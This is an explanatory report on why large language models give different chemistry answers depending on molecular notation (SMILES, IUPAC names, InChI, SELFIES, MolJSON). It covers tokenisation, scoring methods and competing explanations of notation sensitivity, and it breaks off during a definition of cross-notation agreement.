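# Chemistry failures in large language models and what sensitivity to notation shows about understanding

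## How molecules are written as text for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Chemists now ask such models to predict reaction products, estimate whether a compound dissolves in water, or work out a structure from a description. Someone first has to write the molecule as text. Chemists have developed many systems for doing this, which this report calls notations.

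The choice of notation matters a good deal. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) gave 16 language models the same molecules in nine notations. Accuracy varied with the notation, and no notation did best on all eight tasks. Notation sensitivity is a change in a model's answers or accuracy when only the notation of the molecule changes. Some researchers conclude that the models match surface patterns and lack basic chemical understanding, since anyone who understood the molecule should give the same answer in any notation. Others attribute the sensitivity to more specific problems, such as reading the string, retrieving a stored fact, writing the answer, or relying on memorized training examples. Telling these explanations apart requires some familiarity with the strings and with the form in which a model receives them.

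### The molecular graph

Every notation discussed here, except everyday names, is meant to encode the molecular graph, which consists of a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them. "Graph" is used here in the mathematical sense of a set of points with lines joining some of them.

Aspirin has nine carbon atoms, eight hydrogens and four oxygens. Six of the carbons form a ring, and two neighbouring ring carbons each carry a side group. One is a carboxylic acid group, in which a carbon is double-bonded to one oxygen and single-bonded to another that carries a hydrogen. The other is an acetyloxy group, in which an oxygen links the ring to a carbon that is double-bonded to another oxygen and single-bonded to a carbon with three hydrogens. Chemists call such recurring clusters functional groups because they largely determine how a molecule reacts.

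A molecule's graph has no first atom or reading direction, so each notation needs a rule for converting it into a line of text. The notations differ mainly in that rule.

### Aspirin in several notations

"Aspirin" is a trivial name, the everyday name of a compound. It doesn't describe the compound's structure, so a reader has to know the structure already.

The systematic name, or IUPAC name, follows the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. The *Aspirin* record in PubChem, a large public database of compounds, gives it as 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid. "Benzoic acid" is the six-carbon ring with a carboxylic acid group attached, "acetyloxy" is the other side group, and "2" means that this group is on the ring carbon next to the one with the acid. Systematic names vary slightly. The *acetylsalicylic acid* record in ChEBI, a European database, uses 2-(acetyloxy)benzoic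 acid and lists 2-acetoxybenzoic acid as a synonym.

Most of the experiments use SMILES, a notation that dates from 1988. A SMILES string records a walk through the molecular graph, listing atoms, branches and ring closures in the order of the walk. ChEBI's string for aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. It decodes as follows under the rules in *SMILES*, a chapter of the manual from the software company Daylight.

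| Piece of the string | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `C` | a carbon, with three hydrogens left unwritten |
| `C` | the next carbon, on a single bond to the first |
| `(=O)` | a branch: an oxygen on a double bond to the carbon just before the bracket |
| `O` | an oxygen on a single bond to that same carbon |
| `c1` | the first ring carbon; the digit marks a bond still to be closed |
| `cccc` | four more ring carbons, each with one unwritten hydrogen |
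| `c1` | the sixth ring carbon; the matching digit bonds it to the first |
| `C` | the carbon of the carboxylic acid |
| `(=O)` | its double-bonded oxygen |
| `O` | its other oxygen, with one unwritten hydrogen |

The hydrogens follow from the usual number of bonds per atom, which is four for carbon and two for oxygen. Lower-case letters mark an aromatic ring, whose bonding electrons spread around the whole ring, making its bonds something between single and double. Other molecules need a few more symbols: `#` for a triple bond, square brackets for charged or unusual atoms, `@` and `@@` for the two mirror-image arrangements around an atom, and a full stop between separate molecules.

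The two ring carbons that carry the side groups are bonded to each other, but they are six characters apart in the string. Only the matching ring digits, the two 1s, mark this bond.

One molecule usually has many valid SMILES strings, because the walk can start at any atom and take the branches in any order. Starting from the acid end gives `O=C(O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O`, a randomised SMILES for aspirin. The ring digit is also arbitrary, so `CC(=O)Oc2ccccc2C(=O)O` is still aspirin. A writer can also show the ring with alternating double and single bonds, as in `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, which chemists call the kekulised form.

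Software produces one string per molecule by using fixed rules to choose a single walk, and the result is called the canonical SMILES. The rules differ between programs, and sometimes between versions of the same program, so a molecule can have more than one canonical SMILES. For the same drug, PubChem labels the kekulised string above "Canonical SMILES", ChEBI gives the lower-case one, and NCATS, a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, has a third string ending in `C(O)=O`.

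InChI, an identifier that IUPAC developed for databases, instead describes a molecule in layers separated by slashes. Aspirin's InChI opens with `InChI=1S/C9H8O4`, which gives the version and the chemical formula. The next layer lists the connections between numbered atoms, here carbons 1 to 9 and oxygens 10 to 13. It starts with `c1-6(10)13-8`, which means that atom 1 bonds to atom 6, atom 6 also bonds to atoms 10 and 13, and oxygen 13 bonds to ring carbon 8. The rest of that layer, `-5-3-2-4-7(8)9(11)12`, covers the rest of the ring and the carboxylic acid. The final layer, `h2-5H,1H3,(H,11,12)`, shows where the hydrogens are. The string doesn't mark double bonds, so a reader has to infer them from the hydrogens.

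Chemists developed SELFIES for programs that generate new molecules, and every sequence of its symbols decodes to a valid molecule. Aspirin becomes `[C][C][=Branch1][C][=O][O][C][=C][C][=C][C][=C][Ring1][=Branch1][C][=Branch1][C][=O][O]`. To guarantee validity, SELFIES gives some symbols two meanings. Straight after a branch symbol, `[C]` stands for the length of the branch instead of a carbon atom. The string therefore has eleven `[C]` or `[=C]` symbols, although aspirin has nine carbons.

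An explicit graph format avoids the walk altogether and lists every atom and bond. The older one is CML, the Chemical Markup Language. A recent one is MolJSON, which Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, designed for language models to read and write. The first four atoms of aspirin, `CC(=O)O` in SMILES, look like this in MolJSON:

```
"atoms": [{"id": "C1", "element": "C"}, {"id": "C2", "element": "C"},
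          {"id": "O1", "element": "O"}, {"id": "O2", "element": "O"}, ...]
"bonds": [{"source": "C1", "target": "C2", "order": 1},
          {"source": "C2", "target": "O1", "order": 2},
          {"source": "C2", "target": "O2", "order": 1}, ...]
```

The whole molecule takes thirteen atom entries and thirteen bond entries, which can be listed in any order. MolJSON leaves hydrogens implicit, whereas the CML that Raja and colleagues used gives a hydrogen count for each atom.

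### What is on the surface and what a reader must work out

All of these notations except the trivial name determine the same graph, but a given fact can be easier to read from one notation than from another. Raja and colleagues gave models 200 molecules, each with at least two rings, and asked how many atoms of a given element each molecule contains. The last column shows how often GPT-5.4 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, got the number right.

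| Notation | On the surface | To work out | Correct atom counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUPAC name | functional groups and their positions | number of atoms | 91% |
| Canonical SMILES | each non-hydrogen atom, double bonds outside aromatic rings | totals, hydrogens, functional groups, neighbours across a ring closure | 81.5% |
| Randomised SMILES | the same | the same | 82.5% |
| SELFIES | bond types | which symbols are atoms, and all the rest | 40.5% |
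| InChI | formula, hydrogens | double bonds, functional groups | 100% |
| MolJSON | each non-hydrogen atom and each bond between them | totals, hydrogens, functional groups | 100% |
| CML | the same, with hydrogens per atom | totals, functional groups | 99.5% |

The perfect score for InChI is less impressive than it looks because the model can copy the answer from the formula. Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs*, use octane as an example. Its eight carbons are eight letters in SMILES, `CCCCCCCC`, but the "oct" in its name and the `C8H18` in its InChI give the number directly. In their own counting test, on four older models, scores were close to perfect with InChI but only about 40% with IUPAC names, which was still well above SMILES.

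In another of Raja and colleagues' tasks, the model counts hydrogen-bond donors, roughly the places where a hydrogen is attached to an oxygen or a nitrogen. GPT-5.4 Mini was right on 98% of molecules written in CML, 81% in canonical SMILES and 79.5% in MolJSON. CML and MolJSON both list the graph atom by atom, so the hydrogen counts in CML probably account for much of the gap between them.

All 16 models did at least as well with IUPAC names as with any other notation tested when picking which of four molecules fit a written description. Descriptions of molecules tend to use the same words as their IUPAC names.

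### Tokens and training

Before a language model processes text, a separate program, the tokeniser, cuts it into short pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a whole number from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these numbers instead of letters. *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models* (Wadell, Bhutani and Viswanathan, 2024) describes a language model as treating text as a probability distribution over tokens, given the tokens around them.

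In next-token training, the model is given the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later stages train the model further, but its input is still a sequence of token numbers. If the model has anything like a molecular graph inside it, training produced it because it helped to predict text or, in later stages, to earn a reward.

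Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. As Heidenreich (2026) describes in *Where to cut, how deep*, this method starts from the smallest symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new piece, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. For a general-purpose model the sample is mostly ordinary text, so the merges reflect patterns common in ordinary text and produce chemically sensible cuts only by chance. Even when a tokeniser is trained only on SMILES, the cuts depend on the algorithm. Heidenreich compared byte-pair encoding with its main rival on the same molecules, and the rival produced 29 to 41% more tokens.

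In *The Tokenization Bottleneck*, Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues (2025) show how the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3 model splits `COC(=O)c1ccc(C)cc1`, a ring with an ester group, into `C`, `OC`, `(=`, `O`, `)c`, `1`, `ccc`, `(C`, `)`, `cc` and `1`. The ester group at the front is spread across five tokens, the last of which also contains the first atom of the ring. The other five ring carbons are in `ccc` and `cc`. The model receives each of these as a single number, so it has to learn that `ccc` stands for three atoms.

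Baker and colleagues found an error that tokenization may explain. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives `NNc1nncc2ccccc12` as nine tokens, ending with `12`. In SMILES those digits close ring 1 and ring 2, but the same token represents the number twelve in ordinary text. GPT-4o miscounted the carbons, although a person who knows hardly any chemistry could count the letter c. It counted correctly when given the name, phthalazin-1-ylhydrazine. One example is weak evidence, and the model may have memorized the formula because the compound is the blood-pressure drug hydralazine.

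It is less clear how much the bad cuts matter. Baker and colleagues separated the atoms in SMILES strings with spaces, commas or explicit bond symbols, and GPT-4o's predictions hardly improved. Its score for predicting whether a compound passes from the blood into the brain fell from 79.8 to between 74.8 and 76.5. Kalamkar and colleagues saw a large improvement when they added nearly 18,000 tokens to Llama 3's vocabulary, most of them common SMILES fragments, and then trained the model further on chemical and general text. The median SMILES string shrank from 41 tokens to 10, and the model predicted the right product for 2,507 of 4,062 reactions, compared with 201 after the same further training with the old vocabulary.

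These findings can both be true because Baker and colleagues changed the cuts for a model that had already learned from the old ones, whereas Kalamkar and colleagues changed them before the extra training. Shorter strings, as well as better-placed cuts, could also have contributed to the second result.

With any tokeniser, the model receives a randomised SMILES for aspirin as a different sequence of numbers from the canonical SMILES, and nothing in the numbers shows that the two represent the same molecule.

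### The tasks and how researchers score them

The simplest tasks involve counting parts of a molecule, such as its carbons or rings. They require no chemical knowledge beyond the notation, so they are useful for checking whether a model has recovered the molecular graph.

In a translation task, the model rewrites a molecule in another notation, for example from the name 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid to a SMILES string. This also takes little chemistry, but the model can fail at reading the input or at writing the output.

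In property prediction, a model predicts how a compound behaves. Baker and colleagues used laboratory measurements such as solubility in water and toxicity. Such data are scarce, and their test sets had between 65 and 194 molecules. Wrong answers are also hard to interpret, because a model might recover a molecule's graph perfectly and still mispredict its toxicity. Raja and colleagues chose properties that software can calculate from the graph alone, such as the number of hydrogen-bond donors mentioned above, partly to avoid this problem and partly because the older measurements are probably in the models' training text.

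In forward reaction prediction, the model gets the starting materials and reagents and has to name the main product. For example, given salicylic acid and acetic anhydride, written as `O=C(O)c1ccccc1O.CC(=O)OC(C)=O`, it should answer with aspirin. The task requires knowing how functional groups react as well as being able to read and write the strings.

When the answer is a molecule, researchers usually score it by exact match. Because a randomised SMILES for the right molecule is also correct, they compare the canonical SMILES of the model's answer and the reference. They get these from RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit that rebuilds the molecular graph from each string and writes it out in canonical form. If the answer is an IUPAC name, Runcie and colleagues first convert it to SMILES with another program, OPSIN. A string that RDKit can't turn into a molecule counts as invalid.

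Exact match counts any spelling of the right molecule as correct and any other molecule as wrong, however similar. If the right answer is aspirin, `CC(=O)Oc1cccc(C(=O)O)c1` scores zero, even though it has the same atoms and functional groups and differs only in that one group is a single place further along the ring. Many studies therefore also report a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on the small clusters of atoms that two molecules share. A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other. In Kalamkar and colleagues' reaction test, further training with the old vocabulary raised the original Llama 3's exact matches from 2 to 201, while the average similarity stayed at 0.44.

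A score of zero also doesn't show why the answer failed. If a model leaves one ring digit out of aspirin's SMILES, RDKit rejects the string, even if the model had identified the right molecule before it began to write.

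## The argument from notation sensitivity and its rival explanations

A chemist who knows both notations should reach the same conclusions about aspirin from its SMILES string as from its IUPAC name. In *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, Yan, Chen and Cho (2025) tested whether language models do the same by asking several of them to predict the products of reactions, once from SMILES strings and once from IUPAC names. After a correction for chance, the answers matched at most 1% of the time. They take this as a sign that the models rely more on superficial patterns in the text than on the chemistry.

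The argument has four steps:

1. Chemical facts about a molecule do not depend on the notation someone uses to write it.
2. Anyone who understands a molecule gives the same answer to a chemical question in every notation they are familiar with.
3. Language models give different answers when only the notation changes, even between familiar notations.
4. Language models therefore do not understand the molecules.

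The conclusion follows if the other three statements hold without exception. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a weaker version of the argument that allows exceptions, and that critics use against many supposed abilities of language models. Their example is a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other teachers. The tutor has reason to suspect that the student cheated or memorized the questions. Likewise, if a model fails at tasks that an ability should cover, the ability becomes a less likely explanation of its successes elsewhere.

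How much less likely depends on how often a model with the ability would fail anyway. Let U be the hypothesis that a model understands the molecules, and F the observation that its answers change with the notation. Bayes' rule then gives:

```
odds against U after F = odds against U before F × P(F | not U) / P(F | U)
```

Suppose a model without understanding would fail 95% of the time. If a model with understanding would fail only 5% of the time, observing F multiplies the odds against understanding by 19. If a model with understanding would instead fail 60% of the time, because it misreads strings or garbles its answers, observing F multiplies those odds by only about 1.6. These numbers are invented, but much of the disagreement about notation sensitivity is about the size of P(F | U), the probability that a model with understanding would fail.

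### Equal information and equal ease of use

Few people would dispute that chemical facts are independent of notation, since a compound dissolves in water to the same extent however a chemist writes it. The argument also requires both notations to specify the same molecule. A SMILES string without `@` marks can leave open which of two mirror-image molecules it represents, whereas a full IUPAC name specifies which one. Mirror-image forms of a drug can have different effects, so different answers to the two notations might both be correct. Yan and colleagues took names from PubChem where they could, generated the rest with a translation program, and checked the translations with OPSIN.

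Notations that specify the same molecule can differ in ease of use, as the atom-counting scores showed. Roman numerals specify numbers as exactly as Arabic numerals do, but hardly anyone could multiply CCLXXXV by DCCXCVI without converting them first.

One of the reactions in Yan and colleagues' test has a similar problem. One version of the question gives the starting material as `COc1ccc2c(c1)C(=O)c1ccccc1CC2`, a molecule with a seven-membered ring between two benzene rings. The other uses a name that starts with `5-methoxytricyclo[9.4.0.03,8]pentadeca`, lists the positions of six double bonds, and ends in `hexaen-2-one`. The reagent, which most chemists know as borohydride, appears there as "boranuide". Both versions contain enough information to work out the product, but many chemists would probably need pencil and paper to get from the starting material's name to its structure.

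This example also shows how little a consistent answer proves. Borohydride turns the carbon–oxygen double bond into a single bond with a hydrogen on the oxygen. This removes one character from the SMILES string, changing `C(=O)` to `C(O)`, and changes the final "one" in the name to "ol". A program that had learned only these two edits, and the words that should trigger them, would get the right product in both notations without representing the molecule.

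### How people depend on notation

The claim that understanding makes answers independent of notation is partly about people, and education researchers have evidence on it. Expert physicists sort textbook problems by the principle that solves them, such as force or energy, whereas beginners tend to group them by the objects involved, such as pulleys or inclined planes. An experiment in chemistry education found a similar difference between 11 experts (professional chemists, faculty members and graduate students) and 10 college students taking general chemistry. The participants looked at 14 computer displays that presented chemistry as equations, graphs, molecular animations or video clips. The students relied more than the experts on surface features and less on the underlying chemistry.

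Another experiment tracked the eye movements of thirty beginning organic chemistry students. For each question they could consult a ball-and-stick model, which shows atoms and bonds, or a potential plot, which shows how electric charge is spread over the molecule. At first they tended to rely on the familiar ball-and-stick models, especially when a question was hard. Later in the session, their choice depended on how much they already knew and how well they reasoned.

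These results partly support the critics, because dependence on surface form does go with weaker understanding. But the dependence comes in degrees. The students in both experiments knew some chemistry, and nobody would say they understood nothing about molecules. Neither experiment compared SMILES strings with IUPAC names. Yan and colleagues did not give their test to chemists, so there is no human score to compare with the 1% figure.

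How well people solve a problem can depend on its form even when they know both forms well. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, cite an experiment by psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin on people fluent in two languages. After training on arithmetic problems in one language, participants solved such problems more effectively in that language than in the other. This doesn't suggest that they failed to understand arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues add that the effect was generally smaller than the ones they measured in language models, and they suspect that changes such as unusual capital letters would trouble people less.

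Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, suggest that people may do worse on an unfamiliar version of a task when hurried, but not necessarily when they have ample time to reason and revise. A more plausible standard for chemistry may therefore be that someone who understands a molecule will reach the same answer from any notation they can read, given the time and means to work it out.

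Yan and colleagues' test doesn't clearly meet that standard. Their instructions told the models to "output the product directly", which left little room for working through intermediate steps. This is less of a problem for o1-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini, three OpenAI reasoning models in the test, because such models write hidden intermediate steps before they answer. The two notations also may not have been equally familiar. Most of the models were more accurate with IUPAC names, which Yan and colleagues attribute to a "familiarity advantage" from training text that probably contains more names.

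### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because working memory runs out, even though the grammar is familiar.

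Psychologists use the distinction to design better tests. Babies drop their toys, which might mean that they don't expect things to fall or just that they have poor control of their hands. When researchers instead showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared at them longer than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee that grows up among English speakers never learns to speak, but this may be because its vocal tract is unsuited to English. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

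Firestone recommends the same approach for machines. Researchers can put human limits on a machine, put a machine's limits on people, or adapt the task to each. In one experiment of the second type, people looked at images that looked like noise but that an image-recognition network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People wouldn't have described the images that way unprompted, but when they had to choose from the network's list of labels, they agreed with it more often than chance. The network's labels therefore seemed strange partly because it had to choose from a short list.

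Other differences remain after such adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The networks and the people chose between the same two answers, and blurred vision didn't explain the failure. Firestone regards this as a real difference in ability.

Many language models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception, because the model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. GPT-4o's trouble with a SMILES string ending in `12` may have the same cause, since the two ring digits arrive as one token. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) calls it "auxiliary oversight" to treat every such failure as proof that the underlying ability is missing. The required answer format can also cause failures.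 According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format may still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A chemist could use the same method by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the SMILES strings of the right product and a wrong one.

Researchers also risk expecting more from models than from people. Philosophers use the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman minds against an inflated picture of human ability. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, sceptics of artificial intelligence have examined the machines' scores closely but paid very little attention to how researchers choose and score the human performance used for comparison. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) considers the consequences for tests of grammar. If temporary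 interference inside a model causes some of its mistakes, it may be fair to discount them, as linguists do with slips of the tongue. But if human mistakes reveal more than linguists assume, researchers should count those as well as the models' mistakes, under matched conditions.

None of this shows that a model has the competence. An appeal to hidden competence could excuse any failure unless someone identifies the obstacle, removes it and checks whether the failure goes away. In chemistry, removing the obstacle means giving the model a notation it reads easily or an answer format it can produce.

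The argument also depends on what "understanding a molecule" covers, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. It could mean being able to recover a molecular graph, knowing how functional groups react, or being able to recognize that two strings describe one molecule. Yan and colleagues conclude that models fail to develop an intrinsic understanding of the equivalence between notations. Their results count heavily against the models if understanding includes that recognition by definition, but less if the question is whether a model knows what borohydride does to a ketone.

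### Familiar and unfamiliar forms of the same task

Language models are sensitive to form outside chemistry too. Wu and colleagues took 11 tasks that models did well and changed the conditions while keeping the general method the same. For addition, one such condition is the number base. The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base ten and 63 in base nine, where each column carries at nine. A model with a general method for addition should do about equally well in both bases.

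The four models in the study, which included OpenAI's GPT-4, did consistently worse under the unusual conditions. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues also asked easier control questions, such as which number follows a given one in base nine, to check that the models had grasped the new conditions, and GPT-4 usually had. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to ten, which suggests that memorized examples affected the results.

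Performance was still above chance on most of the altered tasks. GPT-4 also tended to do best on the same problems in the usual and unusual forms. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. They also note that an altered task may require more work. A musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key might recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. Similarly, a model might read a SMILES string by first working out the name of the compound.

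McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 multiply pairs of three-digit numbers. This test is closer to the chemical one because they changed only how they wrote the numbers.

| How the numbers appeared | Example | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 285 | 46% |
| Lower-case words | two hundred eighty-five | 39% |
| Capitals | TWO HUNDRED EIGHTY-FIVE | 35% |
| Alternating capitals | tWo HuNdReD eIgHtY-fIvE | 17% |

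The differences among the first three rows could be due to chance, but the drop for alternating capitals is too large for that. McCoy and colleagues conclude that these systems are language models first, and that how they handle a problem depends on its wording. But alternating capitals probably split the words into unusual tokens, so GPT-4 may have misread the numbers before it began to multiply. It was also wrong on more than half the problems written in digits, so its multiplication was unreliable in any notation.

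Training for reasoning reduces such effects. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, and found that it did about equally well on common and rare versions of several tasks. For example, it could form acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters, although it used far more tokens for the second letters. When the tasks were made harder, o1 again did better on the common versions. Its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher ranged from 47% when the hidden message was an improbable sequence of words to 92% when it was a probable one.

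A more recent test used puzzles about people standing in a line. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote each puzzle in two equivalent ways, for instance by changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", and asked a yes-or-no question about the people at the two ends. Each pair of answers falls into one of three groups. Let R be the share of puzzles that a model gets right in both versions, D the share it gets wrong in both, and U the share it gets right in only one. Then:

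```
R + D + U = 1
average accuracy = R + U/2
agreement = R + D
```

The success of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini depended on the wording for nearly a third of the puzzles (U was 32.9%), even though its overall accuracy was similar on the original puzzles (70%) and the rewritten ones (72%). Agreement can also mislead, because it includes D, the puzzles a model gets wrong both times. Equal accuracy on SMILES strings and IUPAC names therefore wouldn't show that a model handles each molecule the same way in both notations, and a model with perfect agreement could still get the chemistry wrong.

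GPT-5.4's agreement on lines of up to 1,024 people was 79.2% without written reasoning and 99.4% with the most reasoning allowed. With 2,048 people, it fell to 67% even with the most reasoning allowed. Jiang and Zhai presented the longest puzzles differently, so length may not be the only cause.

The rise from 79.2% to 99.4% would be hard to explain if the model lacked the concept of order altogether. Jiang and Zhai distinguish two kinds of failure. A model can build the wrong picture of a problem from its wording, or it can draw the wrong conclusion from the right picture. They caution that pairs of answers cannot show which failure occurred. The same limit applies in chemistry.

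### Potemkin understanding

Right answers can also mislead. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions expose the error.

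"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no human with a wrong interpretation could answer entirely correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it matches f* on the whole keystone but differs from f* elsewhere. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people cannot, a model could pass an exam that would show understanding in a person and still not understand the concept.

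Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases using a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. When a model had defined a concept correctly, its failure rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other tasks.

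*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human scores for comparison. It also treats all the published rates as doubled and halves them, to 28%, 20% and 20%. The correction is right for classification, where guessing would succeed half the time. But Mancoridis and colleagues describe the doubling only for tasks of that kind, so the 40% rates for producing and editing examples are probably the actual error rates. The lack of human scores is the more serious problem, because a keystone is defined by what people can and cannot get wrong.

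Another of their tests resembles a test of notation sensitivity. A model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. GPT-4o's contradictions are hard to reconcile with a stable grasp of the concepts. But reasoning models did not do consistently better when they had to write further questions about a concept, answer them and grade their own answers.

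For chemistry, the potemkin argument means that a correct answer from an IUPAC name is weak evidence of understanding if the model cannot apply the same knowledge elsewhere. One way to check is to ask the same question in a different notation, but the model may then fail because it misread the new string rather than because it doesn't understand the chemistry.

### Five explanations of notation sensitivity

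Suppose a model predicts the product of the borohydride reaction correctly from the name but incorrectly from the SMILES string. This difference has at least five possible explanations.

The model may have learned only which pieces of text tend to follow which, and have nothing that corresponds to the molecular graph. It would then succeed with the name because "-one" often becomes "-ol" in its training text, and fail with the string because it never learned the matching edit.

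The model may fail because it misreads the notation. For example, it could be able to predict what borohydride does to a ketone but lose track of a ring closure and work on the wrong molecule.

Another possible explanation is an access failure, in which the model recovers the structure from the string but doesn't retrieve a fact that it retrieves when given the name. McCoy and colleagues found something similar outside chemistry. GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the instructions mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, although the formula was the same.

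In a writing error, the model identifies the right product but leaves out a bracket or a ring digit when it writes the SMILES string.

Finally, the model may have seen this reaction in training, written with names, and be repeating the answer from memory. In that case, its success with the name is the misleading result, because it never worked out the product in either notation.

The five explanations have different consequences for the argument. A model can understand chemistry well and still make writing or reading errors, although one that often misreads structures is of little use to a chemist. Access failures suggest that the model's knowledge is real but poorly connected. If surface patterns or recall account for all of a model's successes, the critics are right. Several of these causes can also operate together, even in a single answer.

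These explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments can separate them. In the table's experiments, a model starts with a SMILES string and researchers change one condition at a time.

| Explanation | The model also gets the name | The answer can take an easier form | The molecule is new | The model can reason for longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface patterns only | Gain if the name's wording resembles the answer's | Gain only if the new form has familiar patterns too | Accuracy falls as strings look less like training text | Little gain |
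| Reading errors | Large gain, even when counting atoms | No change | No fall if the string is equally easy to read | Gain if the model goes through the string atom by atom |
| Access failures | Large gain on stored facts, none on counting | Little change | No stored fact to retrieve, so the name helps less | Gain if the model first works out which compound it has |
| Writing errors | Little gain | Large gain | No fall if the answer is equally easy to write | Gain if the model checks its draft |
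| Recall | Large gain for well-known compounds | Loss if the model remembers only one form of the answer | Sharp fall in every notation | Little gain on new molecules |

Supplying the name is a weak test on its own, because three of the explanations predict a large gain. The type of name also matters. An IUPAC name can make up for a reading error because it gives the model another way to work out the structure. A trivial name such as "aspirin" helps only if the model has already stored information under that name.

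New molecules help to separate access failures from recall, but it is hard to be sure that they are new. McCoy and colleagues faced the same difficulty with temperature conversions. To exclude memorized ones, they used only numbers above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which ruled out 99.8% of the conversions they found in a sample of web text. They still couldn't be sure that GPT-4 had never seen the remaining conversions.

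The most direct test for writing errors is to ask the model for an easier form of answer, such as a choice between four structures. This also makes guessing easier, so researchers have to compare the model's score with the score expected from guessing. A gain from longer reasoning is harder to interpret, because longer reasoning could help with reading, access and writing. The intermediate steps may show where the gain came from, if they match what the model actually did.

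The idea that models use only surface patterns is the hardest to test, because almost any behaviour fits some set of patterns. It makes a definite prediction only when someone specifies which patterns the model has learned and where they should fail. For example, a rule for replacing `C(=O)` with `C(O)` should fail on a randomised SMILES that writes the same group as `O=C`. A set of rules that gave the right answer for every valid string, including strings for new molecules, would have to track the atoms and bonds in the molecular graph, so using those rules would differ little from reading the structure.

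## Measuring agreement between SMILES and chemical names

Yan and colleagues' figure of at most 1% comes from a test of 300 reactions drawn at random from SMolInstruct, a set of over three million chemistry questions that Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *LlaSMol*. The reactions in SMolInstruct come from US patents. In a December 2024 preprint, Yan and colleagues wrote that their results suggested the models "do not understand chemistry", but they left that phrase out of the journal version of August 2025.

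The test covered OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and LlaSMol-Mistral, a small open model that Yu and colleagues had trained further on SMolInstruct. All of these models are now old, the newest being o3-mini from January 2025. In Yu and colleagues' tests of retrosynthesis, which means working back from a product to its starting materials, GPT-4 got nothing right and Claude 3 Opus got 1.1%. *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* (Su, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 34.9 to 48.8% for four newer models, but on a different and much smaller set.

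### Four answers for each reaction

Yan and colleagues measure agreement using four versions of each question, because the starting materials and the answer can each be in either notation. In every version, the model had to output the product directly. For the borohydride reaction, the four versions require quite different amounts of writing.

| Input | Requested answer | What the model has to write |
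|---|---|---|
| SMILES | SMILES | the starting material's string, with `C(=O)` changed to `C(O)` |
| SMILES | IUPAC name | a complete name, worked out from the string |
| IUPAC name | SMILES | a complete string, worked out from the name |
| IUPAC name | IUPAC name | the starting material's name, with "one" changed to "ol" |

Yan and colleagues compare only answers that are in the same notation. If A(S→I) stands for the name a model gives after reading SMILES strings, and likewise for the other three, their definitions are:

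```
match in SMILES = 1 if A(S→S) = A(I→S), otherwise 0
match in names  = 1 if A(S→I) = A(I→I), otherwise 0

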